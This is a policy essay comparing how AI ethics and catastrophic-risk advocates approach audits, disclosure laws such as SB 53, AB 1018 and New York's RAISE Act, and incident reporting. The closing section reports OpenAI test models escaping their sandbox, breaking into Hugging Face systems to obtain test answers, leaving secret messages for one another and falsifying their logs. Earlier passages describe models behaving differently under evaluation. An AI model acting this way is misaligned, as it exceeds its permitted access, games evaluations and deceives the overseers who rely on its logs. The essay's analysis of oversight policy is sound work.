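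The students could not establish that about 95 per cent of the employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, an employer meets that test if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same program and only one might be covered, depending on how much each said it relied on the score. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

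An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software at all, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have commissioned an audit and kept the result private. The study's term for this is "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that have complied, but they can't tell which of the others have not.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Hiring software in New York may be fairly even-handed, or employers with bad figures may have chosen not to publish them, a possibility that *Null Compliance* also raises. Those employers had good reason to withhold their figures. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a far more expensive discrimination case. The published audits are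 probably too favourable a sample to show much about hiring software in general.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and does not require employers to fix anything, so even a poor published result has no direct consequence. The drafters optimistically relied on job seekers to read the audits and avoid employers with unfair tools, but the city keeps no central collection of audits, so applicants have to find each one themselves. Applicants who object to the software can ask for another process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it. Most employers lease their software from vendors, and the law places no duties on those vendors, so the auditor usually cannot examine the training data or the model.

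Enforcement depended on complaints to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, but an applicant who cannot tell whether an employer used a covered tool has little basis for a complaint. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). Among 32 companies, the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026).

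Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted most of the recommendations. Better enforcement would probably produce more audits, but it would not change the definition that lets employers exempt themselves or add the missing pass mark.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Safety auditors, by contrast, have no law comparable to New York's, but companies have gradually let them see more. METR once insisted that people not call its early work an audit. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that its tests of GPT-4 and Claude had been informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, without the access a proper evaluation needs or any right to tell outsiders what it found. By the spring of 2026, METR could publish a critical review, though Anthropic still had a general veto over it. Anthropic did not use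 the veto and made no redactions.

Access became more urgent as safety researchers lost confidence in testing only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such testing is not enough. Staff may use a dangerous model inside the company long before its release. The risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them, concluded that evaluators need to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

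In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised something close to that. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

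| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to an employee's, for six METR staff | Selected models, data, records and staff, according to the needs of each assessment |
| Subject | METR's own risk assessments | An agreed subject for each assessor |
| Publication | The company has no veto | Assessors publish, after a possible delay |
| Redaction | The company can remove sensitive non-public information | The company can ask assessors to remove confidential information, including evidence |
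| Right to explain gaps | METR may disclose that redactions happened and whether they mattered | Apollo may explain how redactions limit its conclusions |

OpenAI's terms are the narrower of the two. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Apollo Research's six evaluators have four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI systems behave, has six weeks on site to examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

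Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes these terms at length, welcomed the pilot and the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz also thought that Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, seemed to be doing contract work, since its main audience was OpenAI's own researchers. Helping a developer debug its training runs may do a lot of good, but it is hardly an audit of the developer.

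Anthropic's terms have already had a hard test. METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time workers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

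So the public received the conclusion but had to take much of the reasoning on trust. When Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked about the redactions, Anthropic would not give the committee the full report either. In its reply, the company argued that the missing information could help other developers move faster, but admitted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

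The argument about rivals is serious, because a catastrophic-risk advocate might well prefer that the methods behind faster AI research stay secret. But the company also has an ordinary commercial interest in secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell which reason explains a particular gap. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that the same problem recurred throughout the negotiations, since information that a laboratory regards as valuable property is often what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. METR's right to describe the gaps helps a good deal, since readers at least know how much they are missing. A bias audit seldom raises this difficulty, because an impact ratio does not reveal how the software works.

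### Can audits strengthen the companies they examine?

Some of the sharpest criticism of audits comes from the ethics camp. In 2023 the AI Now Institute warned that audits can entrench the power of technology companies and distract from more structural remedies. An audit examines a system that someone has already decided to build, and usually ends with advice on improving it. A company that passes can advertise the result, even though the people subject to the system may never have had a say in whether it should exist. For example, software that claims to read a candidate's character from a video might be worthless even if it selects candidates from different groups at equal rates.

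The AI Now Institute and other civil society groups made several of these points in a joint statement at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. They wanted examiners to study AI systems where people use them, and to ask whether AI is the right tool for the job. They wrote that companies should not be allowed to "assign and mark their own homework", and they wanted regulators and researchers to set the terms of access.

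Recent experience supports much of this. In New York the employer decides whether the law applies and hires the auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, agree the terms with them and control much of the evidence that the public sees. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, even if the company doesn't pay it. METR's reviews show that such an evaluator can still be blunt, but METR is a well-known non-profit, and a less established auditor could find it harder to be blunt.

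People who favour audits tend to reply that these are defects of weak audits, and that the law can fix them. They propose four remedies, which would help in different places:

- Accreditation would let a public body exclude auditors who lack skill or have a stake in the result. Expertise matters as much as access, as Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, remarked of the METR arrangement, according to EconoTimes. But strict entry rules could also reserve the work for large consultancies and shut out the community groups that many ethics researchers want to involve.
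- Mandatory access would mean that an auditor no longer depended on the company's goodwill. In New York it would have to reach the software vendors as well as the employers.
- Public reports would let others check the work. For a hiring tool this could mean a central register of every audit, including the embarrassing ones. For a frontier model it would need someone other than the company to rule on redactions.
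- An oversight board, which Arnold and Toner wanted, would audit the auditors. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after a wave of accounting scandals. That board registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them.

The comparison with accounting is useful, but it makes AI auditing look more developed than it is. Companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, so the accounting board limits that conflict of interest without removing it. It can also hold auditors to detailed accounting standards. An AI board could start overseeing bias audits fairly quickly, because the calculation already exists and lawmakers mainly need to choose a threshold. Safety auditors have no agreed way of deciding how much evidence is enough to call a risk "very low", so a board would have to help create the safety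 standards it enforces.

None of the remedies fully resolves AI Now's deeper objection. A well-run audit shows the public how a system performs, which is little help to people who oppose the system altogether, whether it is face recognition in schools or superintelligence. An audit is useful to them mainly if a regulator can act on the result, for instance by taking the system off the market.

### What legislatures have done

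An earlier version of SB 53, California's frontier AI transparency law, would have required developers to have independent safety audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the last days of the session, lists the removal first among many concessions, which also include a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

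The law kept two references to outside assessment. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that includes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved, though it could comply by truthfully reporting that none were. But a developer must follow its own framework, so any promise of outside assessment in it is binding.

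The law's remaining provisions would not support the kind of audit the ethics camp wants. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A model that gave thousands of women worse career advice would fall outside that definition, even if the 2030 audits had been restored.

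In Congress, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By early December two other proposals went further, though none of the three is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

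Government evaluators would address several of AI Now's complaints, since the company would not choose them or set their terms. They might also be able to read what METR had to leave out. They would not be fully independent, because the federal government is a customer of the large AI companies, and a change of administration could change what the evaluators look for. These bills, too, concern frontier AI, so they would not cover most hiring software.

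### One label, two designs

Both camps clearly agree on third-party audits in name. The 2023 summit statement called for laws requiring independent testing of AI systems at every stage. Its signatories included the Algorithmic Justice League and Deborah Raji, as well as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. A coalition letter in September 2026 again demanded mandatory audits.

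The two camps agree more on the auditor's independence and powers than on what the audit itself should involve. Both want an independent auditor with access that the company cannot withdraw and a right to publish unfavorable findings. A single statute could set those rules for both hiring software and frontier models. It would need a separate chapter for each on scope, evidence and secrecy, and a legislature short of time could easily pass only one chapter. Local Law 144 and SB 53 each cover only one kind of system, and neither would help much with the other camp's main concern.

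There is little sign that the two camps share priorities. Apollo, Transluce and METR will look for deception, subversion and monitoring failures at OpenAI, and none of their announced assessments is about discrimination. Civil society groups did join AI safety groups in supporting SB 53, a bill about catastrophes, which is some evidence of agreement. But that support was for the bill as a whole, not specifically for its audits, and the bill's sponsors kept backing it after the audits were removed.

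## What should AI developers have to disclose?

A transparency law requires developers to publish certain facts, or report them to an official, whether or not anyone has come to inspect. This gives everyone a continuous supply of information, though less than an outside auditor learns about one company in a few weeks.

The ethics camp mostly wants companies to disclose what data a model was trained on, who labelled it and what they were paid, how much energy the training used, and whether the system makes more mistakes about some groups than others. It also wants people to be told when software was used in a decision to refuse them a job or a flat. The catastrophic-risk camp wants developers to disclose their safety plans, the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities, and information about models that only their own staff use.

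These disclosures are meant for different readers. A rejected applicant needs plain-language information about the decision in time to contest it. An official worried about a biological attack needs technical details about a particular model, some of which would be dangerous to publish.

### From datasheets to safety frameworks

AI ethics researchers designed the standard disclosure forms. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", borrowing the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing its operating limits. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they collected it, whom it describes, whether those people consented, and how much any crowdworkers earned.

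A year later Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues introduced model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model. A card describes the uses the developer intended and reports test results separately for each group of people, and for combinations of groups. An overall score can hide poor results for one group. A face classifier that is right about 882 of 900 people with lighter skin and only 68 of 100 with darker skin is still 95 per cent accurate overall.

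AI companies adopted model cards and broadened what they covered. The "system card" that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 still discussed bias, but also covered weapons and whether the model could acquire resources on its own. That September, Anthropic published the first safety framework, a document in which a company states in advance which capabilities would require it to add safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

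Gebru and Mitchell, two of the pause letter's sharpest critics, designed the model card to report bias in AI models. Frontier developers now use a later form of it to report their tests of whether a model could help someone build a bioweapon.

### SB 53's duties

California made these voluntary papers a legal requirement in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text of SB 53, which defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

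Computing power is a convenient test because a company can estimate it before training starts. It is also crude, because a developer that learns to train more efficiently could build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations and not have to disclose anything to the public under this law. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but it cannot make them itself.

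A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. The company must follow its framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

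Each new model also needs a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers need only list the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The law accepts a "system card or model card" that contains all this information.

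Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses in-house. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

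Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so the act sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that publishes nothing.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Nearly all of these duties depend on the act's definition of "catastrophic risk", which has two parts. The first is the scale already mentioned, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion of property damage in one incident, and the risk of it must be foreseeable and material. The second is cause. In that incident the model must do one of these things:

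- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes falls in share value, lawful activity by the federal government, and information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

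Both parts must be present, which excludes many harms that most people would call catastrophic. If a chatbot encouraged 60 lonely people to harm themselves over a year, those would be 60 separate incidents, probably involving none of the listed causes. Catastrophic-risk advocates could defend the narrow boundary because a law aimed at rare disasters needs one that engineers can test against. But it excludes almost everything that AI ethics advocates study.

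SB 53 was already far narrower than the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and legislators narrowed it further before passing it. Besides dropping audits and cutting the maximum fine, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They removed models below the computing threshold from the bill's coverage, along with the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. They also replaced an earlier version's public assessments of internal use with confidential summaries. This last change was probably the biggest loss for the catastrophic-risk camp, because outsiders have no other regular source of information about unreleased models.

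### AB 1018, the bill on automated decisions

The ethics camp's nearest counterpart was AB 1018, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that analysed SB 53. AB 1018 covered automated decision systems, meaning software whose score, classification or recommendation helps decide, for example, who gets a job, a loan or medical care. It had no computing threshold, so it could apply to even a very simple program.

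The argument for the bill was that people cannot challenge a decision they do not understand. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018* (2025), an analysis of the bill's July 2025 version, gave the example of a recruiting tool that Amazon had been building since 2014. By 2015 the company had realised the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The public found out in 2018, when people familiar with the project talked to Reuters.

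The July 2025 version of AB 1018 would have required developers to look for this kind of fault and report it to customers. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026) shows that the bill no longer included this requirement by the end of August 2026.

| | July 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers assess accuracy and likely disparate impact for each approved use | No duty to test |
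| Outside check | Independent auditors, with public summaries of their findings | None |
| Before a decision | Written details of the system and the personal data it uses, with a right to opt out in most cases | Notice that a system is in use, which can be a general notice on a website, and instructions for learning more |
| After a decision | Written explanation within five days | After an adverse outcome only: a short explanation within 30 days, and details on request |
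| Decisions covered | 16 areas, including sentencing and utilities | Seven areas |
| Who can sue | Attorney General, local prosecutors and two state agencies | Attorney General |

Even this version appears to have failed. CalMatters records no vote or other step after 30 August 2026, when the Senate made the bill ready for a floor vote with one day left in the session. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) noted that the session is over, so the bill's supporters would have to introduce a new one.

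The legislature did pass SB 947, under which an employer that relied mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone would have to have a human corroborate the result, tell the worker, and describe the data used if asked (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). At the end of September, Newsom signed limits on how employers may use AI to dismiss, overrule and monitor workers (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). Workers therefore gained new protection, but tenants, patients and borrowers did not get the protections AB 1018 had offered them.

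### A refused loan and a dangerous virus

Suppose a bank's software scores a woman's car loan application and the bank turns her down. SB 53 would not help her find out why. The software is almost certainly too small to count as a frontier model. Even if the bank had built it on top of one, the developer's report would list the model's languages and summarise its weapons tests, neither of which would explain the bank's decision.

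Under the last version of AB 1018, she would learn that software had contributed to the refusal. On request, she could find out which of her characteristics it had assessed, where the bank got the data, which factors had counted most and whether a person had looked at the result. If the bank had more than 25 employees, she could correct mistakes in her data and appeal.

That is a smaller advance than it sounds, because federal law already requires lenders to give rejected applicants their main reasons. A lender that sends the federal notice would not have to send a second one, and AB 1018 doesn't make clear whether the federal notice would then have to include everything the bill requires. Using an ordinary credit score would not by itself trigger any duty under the bill. The appeal would probably have helped her more than the extra information.

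She would still not know whether the software refuses women more often than men with the same finances, which no applicant can work out from her own file. The July 2025 version would have required the developer to assess this and give the bank its findings, and the Attorney General could have demanded an unredacted copy.

An official who wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus would learn nothing from AB 1018, which excludes generative AI that nobody intends or advertises for profiling people. Under SB 53, the official could see the developer's threshold for biological capabilities, a summary of its tests, and how much outsiders took part in them. Officials at the Office of Emergency Services whose jobs give them access could also read the quarterly summaries about internal models.

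But the developer writes all of these documents and decides how much detail a summary needs. The developer must keep the redacted passages for five years, yet the act gives agencies no procedure for requesting them. On this point, the July 2025 version of the ethics camp's bill was better designed for regulators than the catastrophic-risk camp's law.

### What companies publish now

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows how much developers disclose when few laws compel them. It covers both camps' interests, and some of its authors, including Shayne Longpre and Sayash Kapoor, also wrote the researcher safe harbor proposal. The researchers give each company a point for each of 100 specified pieces of information it has disclosed about its flagship model. These cover how the model was made, including its data, computing power and energy use; the model itself, including its capabilities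 and risks; and what happens after release, such as who uses it and to what effect. Companies can submit information and respond to their draft scores.

Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues published these scores in December 2025:

| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
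| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| xAI | 14 |

The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. It fell partly because the researchers replaced many indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Still, IBM's score makes it hard to argue that companies couldn't answer the questions. The index measures openness rather than good conduct, so a company earns the same point for publishing an alarming test result as for publishing a reassuring one.

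Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. Two of these are long-standing concerns of the ethics camp. SB 53, by contrast, requires frameworks that the major developers were already publishing voluntarily, according to the act's findings. The law may usefully prevent them from stopping, but it covers the information they had been most willing to disclose.

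A Californian law separate from SB 53 requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, according to the digest of SB 53 reproduced by CalMatters. It applies to small developers as well as large ones, but does not cover labour conditions or energy.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after winning an agreement to rewrite it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace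 its whole text with California's, and its sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated to keep several of his provisions. She signed the rewritten version in March 2026.

The rewritten text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's computing and revenue thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk, redaction rules, and requirements for a framework and a report on each model. It is stricter in several smaller ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California's law requires only a description. Developers need the state's approval to report on internal use less often than every three months. Fines for violations after the first can reach $3 million. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years, and share the cost of the office that supervises them. The deadline for reporting incidents is also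 much shorter.

That office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can write regulations, which may include "additional reporting or publication requirements" (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). This is probably the most important difference from California, where any new disclosure duty needs a new law.

It is too early to know how the office will use the power, but nothing in the act would help the woman with the car loan. Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November, the office opened registration for large developers, and the state's Attorney General set up a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

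### Does disclosure change anything without standards?

Sceptics from either camp can object that a company may satisfy a transparency law by accurately describing bad practice. The Assembly committee acknowledged that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore comply by publishing a threshold for biological danger that is far too high.

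Supporters reply that a published framework binds the company that wrote it. If a developer promises to test every model for help with weapons and then skips a test, the Attorney General can seek a fine. This improves on voluntary promises, which companies could drop without penalty. But it also gives company lawyers a reason to promise less and to use vague wording, since a vague commitment is nearly impossible to break. A developer can also rewrite an inconvenient commitment, as long as it publishes the change and a justification on time. New York's requirement for detail should discourage the vaguest drafting, but someone will have to decide how much detail is enough.

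Disclosure lets other people act. METR could criticize Anthropic's survey of 16 employees only because Anthropic had included it in a risk report. Legislators who compare ten frameworks will also know much more about which standards are practical. But an accurate summary can still mislead, as Anthropic's public statement about the speed of its research did.

Disclosure advocates' favorite precedent is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986. It made American factories report how much of each listed chemical they released, but set no new limits. Reported releases fell by nearly half in a little over a decade. Some of that fall came from changes in how factories counted, but much of it seems to have been real. Under the inventory's strict reporting standard, all factories reported the same chemicals in the same unit, so a newspaper could rank them.

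SB 53's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the act doesn't specify which tests a developer should run or how to express the results, so two companies' summaries may not be comparable. The July 2025 version of AB 1018 came closer to this standard because it named what every developer would have to measure. I don't think these gaps make SB 53 worthless.

 Common test formats would repair much of the defect, and New York's office could require them by regulation.

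Individuals need a different kind of disclosure. The woman with the car loan gains little from comparing lenders' documents, but she can use an explanation of the decision if she also has the right to correct her file and appeal. Without those rights, she mainly learns from a notice that the decision went against her.

### Shared tools, separate subjects

AI ethics and catastrophic-risk advocates nominally agree, completely or almost completely, on mandatory disclosure. Both have called for it since 2023, and both have produced disclosure formats that developers use.

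The two camps agree only weakly on the design of disclosure rules, and less than they do on audits. They could share rules on how to publish, such as comparable formats, limits on redaction and a regulator's right to see the full version, but they want those rules applied to different subjects. Neither SB 53 nor AB 1018 requires a serious disclosure on the other camp's subjects. A single law can cover both, as the European Union's AI Act does. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and document their energy use, and requires developers of the most powerful models to assess large-scale risks as well.

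The bill texts offer only indirect evidence about priority, and that evidence is discouraging. None of the deletions on the Assembly committee's list for SB 53 concerned bias, training data, labour or energy. The catastrophic-risk camp doesn't seem to have traded those items away, since the bill apparently never included them.

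## Which AI incidents should be reported, and to whom?

An incident report describes something that went wrong, so it is better evidence than a safety framework for anyone who doubts the developer's expectations about what will go wrong. A reporting law must specify which events count, who receives the report and who else may read it. AI ethics advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates need different answers to all three questions.

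### What pilots and security teams report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descending towards Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the instructions for the approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

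Since 1976, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected confidential accounts of mistakes and close calls from pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA, which has no power to punish airlines or pilots, runs the system, removes the names and publishes many of the accounts in a searchable database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Separately, airlines must immediately notify federal investigators of accidents and of certain serious events, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt. The investigators publish their findings.

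Cybersecurity rules put more weight on reporting quickly and informing victims. European data-protection law gives a company 72 hours to tell a regulator about a leak of personal data, and the company must also tell the people affected if the leak puts them at high risk. California has required companies to notify residents of such leaks since 2003. People who know about a leak can change their passwords or watch their bank accounts.

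AI incident reporting includes voluntary public databases and, more recently, mandatory reports to an authority. The best-known database, the AI Incident Database, opened in 2020 and holds well over a thousand incidents. Anyone can submit an incident or read the entries. But its editors rely mainly on news coverage, so they miss incidents that companies keep private, and a rising count may only mean that journalists are paying more attention. A mandatory report comes from the company, which knows much more, but usually only officials can read it.

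### Three definitions of an incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four classes of event, which it calls "critical safety incidents". Legislators changed these classes between July and September 2025, as two analyses from those months by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection show.

| Class of event | July 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Unauthorised access, alteration or theft | The same, but only if death or bodily injury results |
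| Catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk, set at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | The same, with the human threshold lowered to 50 |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Death or bodily injury only |
| Deception | The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | The same, but only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

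The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the new harm requirements among the concessions to the bill's opponents. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying. The concession has since spread to New York and Illinois, which use the same definition.

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four results: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious harm to property or the environment; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. Only the clause on rights lacks the word "serious", so on a plain reading even a modest breach counts, although a regulator could pursue only large-scale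 ones.

The Act requires two groups of companies to report incidents. Makers of "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit and policing, normally have 15 days to tell a national authority, or ten days after a death. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must inform the public bodies that protect those rights. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report to both the EU's AI Office and national authorities.

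The AI Incident Database has the broadest definition of an incident. It accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs a similar public monitor, reserves "incident" for events that caused harm and calls those that plausibly could have done so "hazards".

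### Three cases

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family for a theft he had not committed. Facial recognition software had matched his driving-licence photo to a blurred image of the thief. The police held him for about 30 hours.

The next case is a composite. A teenager talks to a general-purpose chatbot about suicide for months, the chatbot sometimes encourages him, and he kills himself. Several families have described deaths like this in lawsuits.

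The last case happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards and confined the models to an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do it. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own five days later.

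| Case | SB 53 | EU AI Act | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrest after a facial recognition match | No | Probably, by the maker of the software | Qualifies, but nobody has to report it |
| Suicide linked to a chatbot | Almost certainly not | Probably, if the chatbot runs on one of the most powerful models; otherwise usually not | Qualifies, but nobody has to report it |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | No, according to the state, though this is arguable | Arguable | Qualifies, but nobody has to report it |

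The European column describes the Act's text rather than current practice, because the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

The arrest falls outside SB 53 because face-matching software is far too small to be a frontier model. It is probably a serious incident under the European Act, but the software's maker may never hear of it. Police forces that use such a system have to inform the maker of serious incidents, yet they are allowed to withhold sensitive operational data, so an arrest that embarrasses the force could easily go unreported.

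The suicide comes closer to what SB 53 covers, because it involves a death and perhaps a frontier model. But one death is not a catastrophe under the act, and a chatbot that says terrible things to a user has not escaped anyone's control in the ordinary sense. California addressed companion chatbots in a separate law, SB 243, signed in October 2025. It requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how many users died.

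### Did the Hugging Face breach have to be reported?

Soon after the breach became public, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tested it against California's definition. Every class of incident except deception requires a kind of actual harm that nobody suffered here, which left three questions about deception.

The two lawyers could not tell in July whether the models had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The incident arguably happened outside a test designed to provoke deception, since the test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. They thought the hardest condition to meet was materially increased catastrophic risk, because limited financial damage and no injuries fall far short of a catastrophe as the act defines it.

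State officials were more definite. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, then gave her understanding of the threshold, which covered deaths, injuries, damage and the developer's size. She left out deception, and Snow did not correct her.

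The evidence on deception changed about two weeks later. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR's investigation found that the models had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their own activity logs. Few acts would more clearly subvert a developer's monitoring. Whether catastrophic risk increased is still an open question, but the case for a duty to report is much stronger than it looked at the hearing. In September the Office told the site only that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

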